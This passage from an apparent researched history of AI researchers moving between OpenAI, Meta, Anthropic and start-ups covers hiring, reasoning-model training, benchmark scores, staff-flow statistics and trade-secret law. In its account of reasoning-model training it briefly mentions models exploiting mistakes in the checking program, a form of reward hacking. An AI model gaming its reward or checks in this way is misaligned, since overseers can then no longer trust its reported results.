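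Weng's new job also overlaps with something Thinking Machines Lab had tried, a toy version of recursive self-improvement. For Inkling's launch, the company asked the model to fine-tune itself through Tinker. Inkling wrote a training job to stop itself using the letter "e", ran it, checked the result and prepared to switch to the new version, all in about 27 minutes. The demonstration would be poor evidence that Weng carried the idea back to OpenAI, because it is public and OpenAI very probably had more advanced work under way.

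Zoph could have influenced OpenAI's strategy, because he came from a company that helps businesses customise models and took charge of OpenAI's push to sell to businesses. But OpenAI already offered fine-tuning and had released open-weight models before he returned. WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) reported that he left again in June, after five months, without a public explanation. Nothing on the public record ties a change in OpenAI's methods or products to him, Metz, Schoenholz or Weng.

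OpenAI may have gained as much from weakening a competitor as from what the returning staff knew. Kahn and Goldman's source suspected that Simo saw a chance to disrupt Murati's fundraising, since investors dislike losing founders. If that was the aim, the hiring had limited success. Thinking Machines Lab finished Inkling without Zoph, Metz and Tulloch, and released its second generation of models without Weng.

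## 2025 and 2026: Meta hires from OpenAI, Anthropic and others

Meta was already recruiting from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic when it approached the staff of Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Unlike a start-up, Meta had a large AI organisation and a well-known series of models, so outsiders can compare its work before and after the recruits arrived.

### Why Meta started again

In April 2025 Meta released Maverick and Scout, the first two models of its Llama 4 series. Like earlier Llamas, they were open-weight. Neither was a reasoning model, although OpenAI had presented its first one seven months before. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, combines the results of many tests in its Intelligence Index. Maverick scored 18 and Scout 13, according to the company's *Muse Spark* (2026).

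Meta also damaged its credibility. It had entered a specially tuned version of Maverick in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote between anonymous answers, and that version came second. The downloadable version later came 32nd. *Life After Llama* recounts critics' allegations that Llama 4's training data contained test answers. A Meta executive denied this at the time in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, told the Financial Times after leaving the company that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved.

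Meta repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and lost senior researchers to competitors. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data that people have written or graded, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. In a memo on 30 June, published in full by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg told staff that Wang would lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, containing all of Meta's existing AI teams and a small new lab meant to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

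### The recruits

In the memo Zuckerberg introduced eleven recruits. Names such as o1, o3 and o4-mini in the table refer to OpenAI's reasoning models.

| Recruit | Came from | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for reasoning models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode, o4-mini |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o's image generation |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o |
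| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | Post-training, o3, several small models |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | Perception, GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, o3, synthetic data |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Pretraining and reasoning for Gemini |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference (running trained models efficiently) |
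| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, a voice start-up | Speech |

Others joined Meta that summer. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, all computer vision specialists, came from OpenAI, where they had set up the Zurich office, according to Data Phoenix. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, followed in July. Tianhe Yu, Cosmo Du and Weiyue Wang came from Google DeepMind, where they had worked on a model that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Anton Bakhtin came from Anthropic. Daniel Gross joined from Safe Superintelligence.

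These names include twelve people from OpenAI, five from Google DeepMind and two from Anthropic. Less prominent people probably moved without making the news. Both recruits from Anthropic had worked at Meta before. Pobar had spent eleven years there, and Bakhtin had helped build its program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

In late July Zuckerberg named Zhao chief scientist of the new group and wrote that he had been its lead scientist "from day one". OpenAI had credited Zhao as one of more than 20 foundational researchers on o1, according to Wagner (2025), in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*.

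### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

Sam Altman said in June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Fortune (2025) reported that Zhao, Yu, Bi and Ren had agreed to join Meta by the end of the month. Altman later conceded that Meta had got a "few great people" but still denied that it had got the best.

He also predicted that Meta would fail if it tried to copy OpenAI, arguing that a company that copies always heads for where its competitor used to be and never learns to innovate. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports these remarks alongside Dario Amodei's. Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down and some would not even talk to Zuckerberg. Anthropic made no counter-offers because it pays people by fixed levels, and he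 thought it unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. In his view, Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", namely commitment to a mission.

Amodei may be right about his staff, but they also had a financial reason to stay. Anthropic's valuation tripled between March and September 2025, so anyone who left before their shares vested gave up a lot of money. OpenAI's staff also held valuable shares, but more of them accepted Meta's offers than Anthropic's staff did. Pay was probably not their only reason, since researchers told Axios that they also care about access to computing power and influence over what a lab builds, and Meta could offer both.

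### How developers train reasoning models

Of the seven OpenAI recruits in Zuckerberg's memo, all except Chang had worked on reasoning models, and so had Rae and Sun at Google DeepMind. Meta had not released a reasoning model, so it was hiring to fill that gap.

OpenAI has never published its recipe. The version that DeepSeek published in January 2025 works roughly as follows.

1. Engineers take a pretrained model and collect problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. They often fine-tune the model on some worked solutions first.
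2. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out its reasoning before each answer.
3. The program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. A formula compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

   score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

5. Training makes the text of attempts with positive scores more likely and that of attempts with negative scores less likely. Then the cycle begins again with the improved model.

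If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Without being told how to reason, the model learns to write longer solutions, check its work and abandon bad approaches, because attempts that do so succeed more often. Using only this method, with no worked solutions, DeepSeek raised a model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6 to 71 percent.

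The formula is simple, but using it well takes considerable skill. If the model solves a problem every time, or never, all its attempts get the same reward and it learns nothing from them, so engineers need a steady supply of problems that it solves only some of the time. They must also stop it from exploiting mistakes in the checking program and keep training stable over thousands of steps. The recruits from OpenAI had at least a year's practice at this on large models.

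### From Muse Spark to Muse Ember

On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the new group's first model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes changes to three parts of the company's training.

Meta had rebuilt pretraining over nine months, with a new architecture, new optimisation methods and better-chosen data. It fitted a scaling law to small models and concluded that the new recipe needed less than a tenth of the computing power to match Llama 4 Maverick. However, Maverick was a weak baseline, and the whole field had advanced in the meantime. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which would account for a factor of nearly three in a year.

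Meta reported that reinforcement learning smoothly raised both the share of problems the model solves on a single try and the share it solves at least once in 16 tries. If the model had merely become more consistent at problems it could already solve, only the single-try figure would have risen. The model also improved on tasks that Meta had kept out of training.

Meta also penalised long reasoning, because it serves billions of people and every extra word costs money. It did not publish the formula, but in the simplest version

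reward = correctness − λ × length

where λ sets the price of thinking. If λ is 0.02 per thousand pieces of text, a correct answer earns 0.6 after 20,000 pieces and 0.9 after 5,000. On AIME, according to Meta, Muse Spark first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the same problems in far fewer words, and then lengthened its solutions again and did better still.

Meta improved Muse Spark through the summer and released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Meta's paper *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes their progress to training on long-running tasks and to larger base models, which Meta trained at its new Prometheus data centre. Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark predicted for a model with the same score on the kinds of task it had trained for. Meta takes this as a sign that post-training carries over to new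 tasks better when the base model is stronger.

The table shows index scores for Meta's models and for leading models tested at about the same time. The July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), the September scores from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the mid-October scores from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

| 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Leading models |
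|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all higher |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5: 60; GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66; Claude Opus 5: 63 |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra: 53 |
| Late October to November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra: 57 |
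| Late October to November | Muse Ember | 36 | As above |

Only scores from the same period are comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests several times. By July, for instance, it had lowered the original Muse Spark's score from 52 to 43.

Meta came close to the leaders in September and mid-October, then looked much weaker under the fifth version of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October. Tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60 percent of that version. The October score is for Muse Wonder Full and the November score is for the weaker Muse Wonder, so the two scores cannot show whether Meta's models do better on public tests, as one might suspect after Llama 4.

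Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presented Muse Ember on 9 November as a cheap model for tasks that agents repeat all day, such as extracting data and reading long documents. It was the cheapest model to score 36 or more, at 14 cents per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Claude Haiku 5.5 cost 41 cents per task for the same score, and Muse Wonder cost $6.95 for a score eight points higher. Ember has relatively little factual knowledge, but it declines to answer most questions it might get wrong.

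### Whether the techniques came from OpenAI

Reasoning models come closer than most techniques in this history to meeting the four conditions for evidence of transfer. OpenAI had already built them, while Meta had released none before the recruits arrived and released one ten months later. But they fail the condition that the technique not be public, because DeepSeek had published its method five months before Zhao changed jobs. The penalty on long reasoning fails the same condition, because Moonshot had described one in January 2025.

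Even the condition that Meta lacked the practice holds only for its released models. Rishabh Agarwal, who had joined from Google DeepMind before the reorganisation, wrote on leaving Meta in August 2025 that his group had used reinforcement learning to bring a small model close to DeepSeek's performance. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which he published that October with colleagues at Meta and several universities, examined how to make such training predictable, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. None of the eleven recruits in Zuckerberg's memo co-wrote it. Meta would therefore very probably have released a reasoning model without the recruits, though perhaps a later or weaker one.

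Scaling laws are even weaker evidence, because Meta had already used them in 2024, before these hires, to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. If the recruits improved Meta's pretraining, the improvement is as likely to have come from Rae as from anyone hired from OpenAI, because he had worked on Chinchilla, the DeepMind model that corrected OpenAI's scaling rule.

Muse Spark's strengths are more suggestive of what the hires brought to Meta. It scored 80.5 percent on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about images. Of the models Artificial Analysis had tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher, at 82.4 percent. Muse Spark did worse at office work and at using a computer's command line. Yu had led OpenAI's perception team, Bi had led its post-training for images and sound, and the three researchers from Zurich specialized in vision. Muse Spark can also reason with images,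 for example by working through a picture step by step. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could do this in April 2025, and Yu had worked on both.

OpenAI did not publish how it trained that ability, so the method is one of the better candidates for private knowledge that moved with staff. But in May 2025 *DeepEyes*, by Ziwei Zheng and colleagues, described a method for training the same ability, which weakens the case. Meta also had its own strong vision researchers and camera glasses to sell, so it would have put effort into images anyway.

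Meta's hires may also have brought knowledge of how to build small models. Ren and Zhao had worked on OpenAI's "mini" series, whose training methods are also private, and Meta has done best against its rivals on cost. In April, Muse Spark used 58 million tokens (pieces of text) to complete the index's tests, while GPT-5.4 used 120 million. But Meta gives its assistant away to billions of people, so it had a strong reason to cut running costs even without these hires.

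### The turn towards closed models

Among the Meta models that Artificial Analysis had tested, Muse Spark was the first whose weights Meta did not release. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's open-source strategy. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private, so Meta's strategy became more like theirs after it hired their staff.

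The public evidence suggests that Meta's shift towards closed models came from the recruits' managers, though the recruits may also have argued for it. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that Wang and other senior members of the new lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model. Two weeks later Zuckerberg, citing safety, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Wang came from Scale AI and had never worked at either of the safety-motivated labs.

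Meta also had a commercial reason. It had given away a series of models that its competitors could build on, and it now wanted to sell access to its models. It charges developers $4 per million pieces of text they send to Muse Wonder, according to Chen.

Meta has not given up openness altogether. When it launched Muse Spark, it hoped to open-source future versions (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026), and Zuckerberg promised new open models in the Muse family (Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Semafor described the models Meta launched with its Muse assistant in September as open source. But Meta's strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, are closed.

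### Computing power, management and money

Meta's capital spending rose from $28 billion in 2023 to $72 billion in 2025, and it expected to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion in 2026, according to DIGIT. Companies with few former OpenAI staff also did well when they had enough chips. In July xAI's Grok 4.5 scored three points higher than Muse Spark 1.1, and in September Grok 4.6 tied with the version of Muse Spark 1.3 then generally available. By then all of xAI's original founders except Musk had left. However, xAI had also benefited from distilling OpenAI's models.

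Computing power alone cannot explain Muse Spark, though. Meta was already one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips when it released Llama 4, and Muse Spark was a deliberately small model. GLM-5.2, whose Chinese developer has far fewer chips, matched Muse Spark 1.1 in July. The scale of Meta's data centres probably mattered more for Muse Wonder.

New management is a stronger explanation. Wang's group could discard old code, ignore the existing teams' plans and choose its own people, which might have helped even if every recruit had come from a university. According to Zuckerberg's memo, Scale AI had a part in developing almost all the leading models, so Wang and the Scale staff who followed him had seen what kinds of training data Meta's competitors ordered, which a lab's own employees would not know. OpenAI and Google reduced their business with Scale after the deal, presumably for that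 reason.

Commercial pressure explains Meta's urgency better than it explains the company's results. ARY News' *Muse Spark* (2026) points out that investors wanted proof that the spending would pay off, but they had also wanted that when Llama 4 came out.

The recruits, the management and the money arrived within weeks of each other, so nobody outside Meta can separate their effects precisely. Most plausibly, the public recipe and Meta's chips would have produced a respectable reasoning model in 2026 anyway, and recruits who had already built several such models saved Meta some months of failed experiments. Altman's prediction has held up only in part. Copying took Meta from far behind to within a few points of the leaders in little more than a year, but Meta has not taken the lead.

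### Who has left

By the end of August 2025, Ethan Knight had already left Meta's new lab, and Avi Verma, whom Meta had recruited from OpenAI, had never started there, according to brainai-pro's *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025), a summary of reporting by The Verge. Both went to OpenAI. Agarwal chose not to join the lab and went to the start-up Periodic Labs.

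Yu announced in August 2026 that he was leaving to found a company, 智东西 reported in *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). He said he wanted to work on something vital to humanity's future that few people were exploring, but did not say what it was. Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had hired from Apple, had already left. Andrew Tulloch, who had come from Thinking Machines Lab, left in September after waiting for Meta to launch its Muse assistant, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026). His next job was not yet known.

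These exits fit Amodei's warning that Meta would attract people who cared less about its mission, but they are weak evidence for it. Thinking Machines Lab lost four of its six founders over a similar period, and those founders had presumably believed in the company they started.

Meta could still recruit, and it hired Luke Metz from OpenAI in the same month that Yu resigned, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Metz had returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab that January, so he brought Meta recent knowledge of two competitors. Yu had worked on GPT-4o at OpenAI and led the team behind Muse Spark, and he will take that experience to his new company.

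## How many people moved, in which direction, and who left Anthropic

Far more people have gone to competing developers from OpenAI than from Anthropic. The table counts people who went from either company to a developer of general-purpose models. The counts are minimums because they include only moves that companies or journalists have reported.

| Destination | From OpenAI | From Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
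| Anthropic | About 14 at its founding, then Leike and Schulman | |
| xAI | Kosic | None known |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever, Levy | None known |
| Thinking Machines Lab | About 20 by February 2025 | Schulman |
| Meta | 12 in summer 2025 | Pobar, Bakhtin |
| **Total** | **About 51** | **3** |

Schulman appears in both columns because he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines Lab. The figure of 20 comes from *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), which cites Reuters' sources as saying that Murati had hired that many people from OpenAI before she announced her company.

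The count surely misses many engineers whose moves never made the news. It may also exaggerate the difference, because OpenAI is older and was larger for most of this period, so it had more people to lose. Two data sets cover ordinary researchers and engineers as well as famous ones.

### Moves between OpenAI and Anthropic

The venture-capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that over 2023 and 2024, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

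SignalFire took its employment histories from LinkedIn, where people write their own profiles and may leave out jobs or update them late. It excluded xAI because the company had not existed for the whole period, and Meta's AI groups because LinkedIn doesn't separate them from the rest of Meta.

SignalFire did not publish the number of people behind either ratio, which makes the ratios hard to interpret. Suppose company A has 2,000 engineers and company B has 500, and in one year 40 engineers move from A to B and 5 move from B to A. The ratio is 8 to 1, but A lost 2 percent of its engineers to B and B lost 1 percent to A, so an engineer at A was only twice as likely to make the move. The ratio would also be 8 to 1 if eight people had moved from A to B and one from B to A, and one more move from B to A would then have halved it.

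SignalFire's phrase "times more likely" suggests that it compared individual engineers' chances of moving, but SignalFire also describes the DeepMind figure simply as a ratio. If it divided the number of moves in one direction by the number in the other, the difference in individual chances was smaller than eightfold, because OpenAI was the larger company in those years.

SignalFire's retention figures are clearer. Among employees who had joined at least two years earlier, 80 percent were still at Anthropic at the end of their second year, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta as a whole. Nolan describes the 80 percent as covering people hired over the last two years, but retention in that group would be higher because it would include people who had only just arrived.

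The flow between DeepMind and Anthropic was the most lopsided of all, at 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour, probably because Anthropic was hiring fast from a much larger organisation and had few people of its own who could move the other way. The ratio does not mean that DeepMind was losing an unusual share of its staff, since it kept its recruits almost as well as Anthropic did.

All these figures predate Meta's recruiting campaign of summer 2025, and SignalFire has not updated them. In January 2026 it was still using the 80 percent figure in advice to start-ups. Its next annual report, SignalFire (2026), covers the kinds of work lab staff do. It found that human resources and recruiting account for 9.2 percent of staff at six leading labs, a higher share than at large technology companies.

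### Arrivals and departures

Nolan (2026) published more recent figures from the British company Zeki Data in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. For several of these companies, it calculated how many people arrived for each person who left.

| Company | Period | Arrivals per departure | Average annual growth in these jobs |
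|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | July to September 2026 | About 2 | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Its latest figure comes from a later period than the other three, so the ranking is only approximate.

A fast-growing company has a high ratio of hires to departures even if its staff leave as often as anyone else's. If two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10, the one that hires 20 has a ratio of 2, while the one that hires 110 has a ratio of 11.

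The growth figures make it possible to correct for this roughly. Growth is arrivals minus departures, so

departures = growth / (arrivals per departure − 1)

For every 100 researchers at the start of the year, this gives about 7 departures at Anthropic (152 / 21) and 21 at OpenAI (97 / 4.7). The calculation assumes that both companies grew in 2025 at their average rate for recent years, which may be wrong. But growth is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, so OpenAI's researchers probably left at a considerably higher rate than Anthropic's.

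Zeki also traced where people went after leaving DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026. Anthropic hired 25 percent of them, Meta 21 percent and OpenAI 14 percent. Those who left included John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold and joined Anthropic in June. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI at almost the same time. Nolan gives no similar breakdown for people leaving OpenAI or Anthropic, though that would be the most useful one for this history.

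Zeki left out managers and executives, so its figures complement press reports well, since those are mostly about senior people. But the figures also omit many of the people with the most influence over a new employer, such as someone in Murati's position. Zeki acknowledges in its method note that relying on public information may also lead to an undercount.

### AI hiring from 2010 to 2022

A much larger study puts these moves in context, although it includes almost none of them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They matched job titles and descriptions against a list of 213 AI-related terms. They recorded a link between two companies whenever someone left an AI job at one for a job at the other, separately for the United States,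 Europe and Southeast Asia and for each year from 2010 to 2022.

AI hiring became more concentrated. In 2010, the tenth of companies that hired the most AI workers received 55.8 percent of those who moved. By 2022, the top tenth received 73 percent. The figure for other kinds of hiring stayed at about 83 percent, so AI hiring became more like hiring in the rest of the labour market.

Companies that had already hired more AI workers also tended to hire more new ones. In the United States, a company with twice as many past AI hires as another could expect slightly more than twice as many new ones (2^1.046 ≈ 2.06).

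To find the central companies, the team used PageRank, a method that Google developed for ranking web pages. A company scores highly if it attracts people from other companies that score highly:

score of company i = 0.15 / N + 0.85 × Σ (score of company j × share of j's leavers who went to i)

Here N is the number of companies, and the sum runs over all of them. If a company with a score of 0.10 sends a fifth of its departing AI workers to company i, that adds 0.017 to i's score. Hiring the same number of people from an obscure company would add much less.

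The team defined the core as the top tenth of companies by this score. In the American AI network, 72.6 percent of core companies stayed in the core from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 percent in the network for other jobs. A small group of companies was therefore hiring a growing share of AI workers, but about a quarter of the group changed every year.

The study by Li and colleagues leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because it includes only companies listed on a stock exchange, and both were private throughout the period. It counts DeepMind as part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The records run to 2024, but the study stops at 2022 because the coverage of job changes worsens after that. Of the main moves in this history, only the departure of Anthropic's founders falls within the study's years, and it was between two private companies.

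The instability at the centre fits what has happened since. According to Nolan, DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires at major AI labs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Anthropic could lose its present advantage as quickly.

### Companies founded by former Anthropic staff

Former Anthropic employees have also founded companies, but so far these are smaller than OpenAI's offshoots and mostly more specialised. The table lists two of them and a comparable company, Periodic Labs, which came partly from OpenAI.

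| Company | Founders and earlier employers | Money raised | What it builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirendil | Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta (Google, Anthropic), Shayan Salehian (xAI), Tara Rezaei (student researcher at OpenAI) | $1.2 billion by November 2026 | Models and agents for AI research |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini (Google, Anthropic) | $335 million by early 2026 | AI that designs chips |
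| Periodic Labs | Liam Fedus (Google, OpenAI), Ekin Dogus Cubuk (Google) | $300 million in 2025 | AI scientists with automated laboratories |

**Mirendil** is the closest to a competitor. Neyshabur and Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. They had been there barely a year, according to Dina (2026) in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*. Kleiner Perkins, one of their investors, writes in *Mirendil building the system that builds systems* that they met at Google through an unsolicited email seven years before the company's launch. Much of their shared experience therefore comes from Google.

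Mirendil launched in June 2026. On 12 November, the company announced that it had raised another $1 billion to make advanced AI research available to every scientist and engineer (Mirendil, 2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the deal valued the company at $5 billion.

Mirendil's best evidence for its approach is a coding model, Mirendil-Base. One researcher pretrained it from scratch in three and a half months, choosing which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, while AI agents ran the experiments. The agents wrote more than 99 percent of the code, and the computing cost less than $10 million, including the small trial runs, according to Rojas (2026), in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*. If other companies can repeat this, new labs will need far fewer people who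 have trained large models before, and hiring from competitors will matter less.

Mirendil's main product, Lor, runs hundreds of agents on code and experiments for days at a time. It was still in private testing in November. Mirendil competes with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding and in tools for AI research, but it has not released a general-purpose assistant. Rojas reports that Lor runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's models alongside Mirendil's own, which makes Mirendil their customer as well.

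Lor is the best candidate for private knowledge that left Anthropic with its staff. In *Investing in Mirendil*, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) explain why their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, led the first investment. They write that Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automated research, at first working alone, and saw what it took to spread it through the company. Mehta would therefore have known the whole early design.

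The practice existed at Anthropic, was not public in any detail, and appeared at Mirendil after Mehta arrived. But Bornstein and Aubakirova write that most major labs have built something similar, so Mehta and Neyshabur could have had the idea without working at Anthropic. Nobody outside the two companies can compare the designs.

The same investors complain that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked help with advanced AI research, as well as with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They see an opening for an independent company because the big labs have little economic reason to sell AI research tools to competitors. If the investors have described Anthropic's policy correctly, two former Anthropic researchers now plan to widely offer a capability that Anthropic restricted.

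**Ricursive Intelligence** has a weaker connection to Anthropic. Its founders, Goldie and Mirhoseini, worked together at Google Brain and were early employees of Anthropic, according to TechCrunch's *How Ricursive Intelligence raised $335M at a $4B valuation in 4 months*. Their company continues the work they are best known for, AlphaChip, which they created at Google. AlphaChip lays out a chip in hours, a job that takes human designers a year or more.

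Ricursive Intelligence (2026) announced in January that it had raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, less than two months after its launch. It calls itself a frontier AI lab, and its lead investor's page, Lightspeed's *Ricursive Intelligence*, describes a plan for self-improving systems "starting with chip design". For now it is more a potential supplier to Anthropic and OpenAI than a competitor. Its founders thought chip makers would rather work with a neutral partner than with a competitor such as Google, according to TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026). A better chip design tool could help every developer, including those that Anthropic considers less careful than itself.

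TechCentral.ie also mentions Humans&, a San Francisco company that former Anthropic and xAI employees founded to work on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a training method rather than a product, so this focus does not show whether Humans& will compete with its founders' old employers.

### Periodic Labs

Former OpenAI staff have also founded companies outside the main competition. One is Periodic Labs, founded by Fedus, from OpenAI, and Cubuk, from DeepMind. It grew out of a conversation between them in early 2025, as Bort (2025) recounts in *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*. Fedus was OpenAI's vice-president of research and a key member of the team that launched ChatGPT, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in ETCentric's *AI Startup Periodic Labs Raises $300M for Scientific Research*.

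Periodic Labs wants AI systems to propose experiments in the physical sciences, run them in automated laboratories and learn from the results. McKay, in *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*, describes this as a move beyond training on internet data. Fedus told The New York Times that Silicon Valley had become "intellectually lazy" and recalled when companies such as IBM and Bell Labs took the physical sciences seriously. McKay says Andreessen Horowitz led the first investment, but Bort says Felicis did.

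Periodic Labs does not sell a general-purpose model, and its data will come from its own experiments, so nobody could have taken that data from OpenAI. Fedus's experience with ChatGPT may help the company train the language models that guide the experiments. But OpenAI loses little business to Periodic Labs, so counting Fedus among the departures would overstate how much they have strengthened OpenAI's competitors.

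### Why OpenAI lost more people

OpenAI and Anthropic differ more sharply in the general-purpose model competitors their former staff founded than in their retention figures. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Of the companies with founders from Anthropic, only Mirendil comes close to competing in that market. The $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab first raised is more than the combined funding Mirendil and Ricursive Intelligence have announced.

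Part of the explanation is that OpenAI is more than five years older than Anthropic, so its researchers had longer to build the reputations that attract investors. Its staff also had unusual reasons to leave, including the fight over Altman's dismissal and the collapse of the superalignment team. Anthropic has had no public crisis of that kind.

SignalFire credits Anthropic's culture, especially the autonomy it gives researchers, and Claude's popularity among developers. These reasons are plausible, but the employment data cannot separate their effect from that of money. DeepMind staff told Nolan that shares in companies about to go public were one of the attractions of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters reported that OpenAI had offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million, and additional shares worth $20 million or more, to stop them from joining Safe Superintelligence.

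So few people have left Anthropic for competitors that it has probably affected other labs' staffing more by hiring their researchers than by losing its own to them. This could change now that Anthropic is public, because its employees will have less reason to stay once they can sell their shares. xAI's founders may have had less reason to stay after the SpaceX merger. Anthropic's researchers have also seen investors put $1.2 billion into Mirendil within a year of its founders' resignations.

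## What leavers can carry: employment law, lawsuits and hiring studies

A researcher who resigns from OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco can usually start work at a competitor the next day. California has voided almost every contract that stops people from practising their profession since 1872, with exceptions mainly for those who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 the ban has also covered contracts signed in other states. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that even hiring hundreds of people from one rival is legal in California, but that it would be a problem if the recruits took confidential documents and their new employer used them.

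A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company that sues must show that it owned the secret and that the defendant acquired it by improper means or disclosed or used it without consent.

Researchers may use their general skills anywhere, but they may not use a former employer's trade secrets, even ones they have only memorised. A former OpenAI engineer, for example, may apply everything they learned about spotting an unstable training run, but may not reproduce from memory the exact data mixture of an unreleased model. This is hard to enforce because California's courts will not bar people from a job merely on the theory that they will inevitably use what they know. OpenAI could not have stopped Shengjia Zhao from joining Meta just because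 he knew how it had trained o3.

The law protects some knowledge of failures too. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's statute, trade secrets can include the results of expensive research proving that a process does not work, according to the act's official comment. But a lab that skips an experiment because a new hire knows it will fail leaves little evidence for a court to find.

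British employers can delay staff from joining or starting a rival. English courts enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than is reasonably needed to protect the business, for example to keep information confidential. Employers can also put people on garden leave, paying them through a long notice period while they stay away from work. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year. That November, the government began consulting on restricting such clauses.

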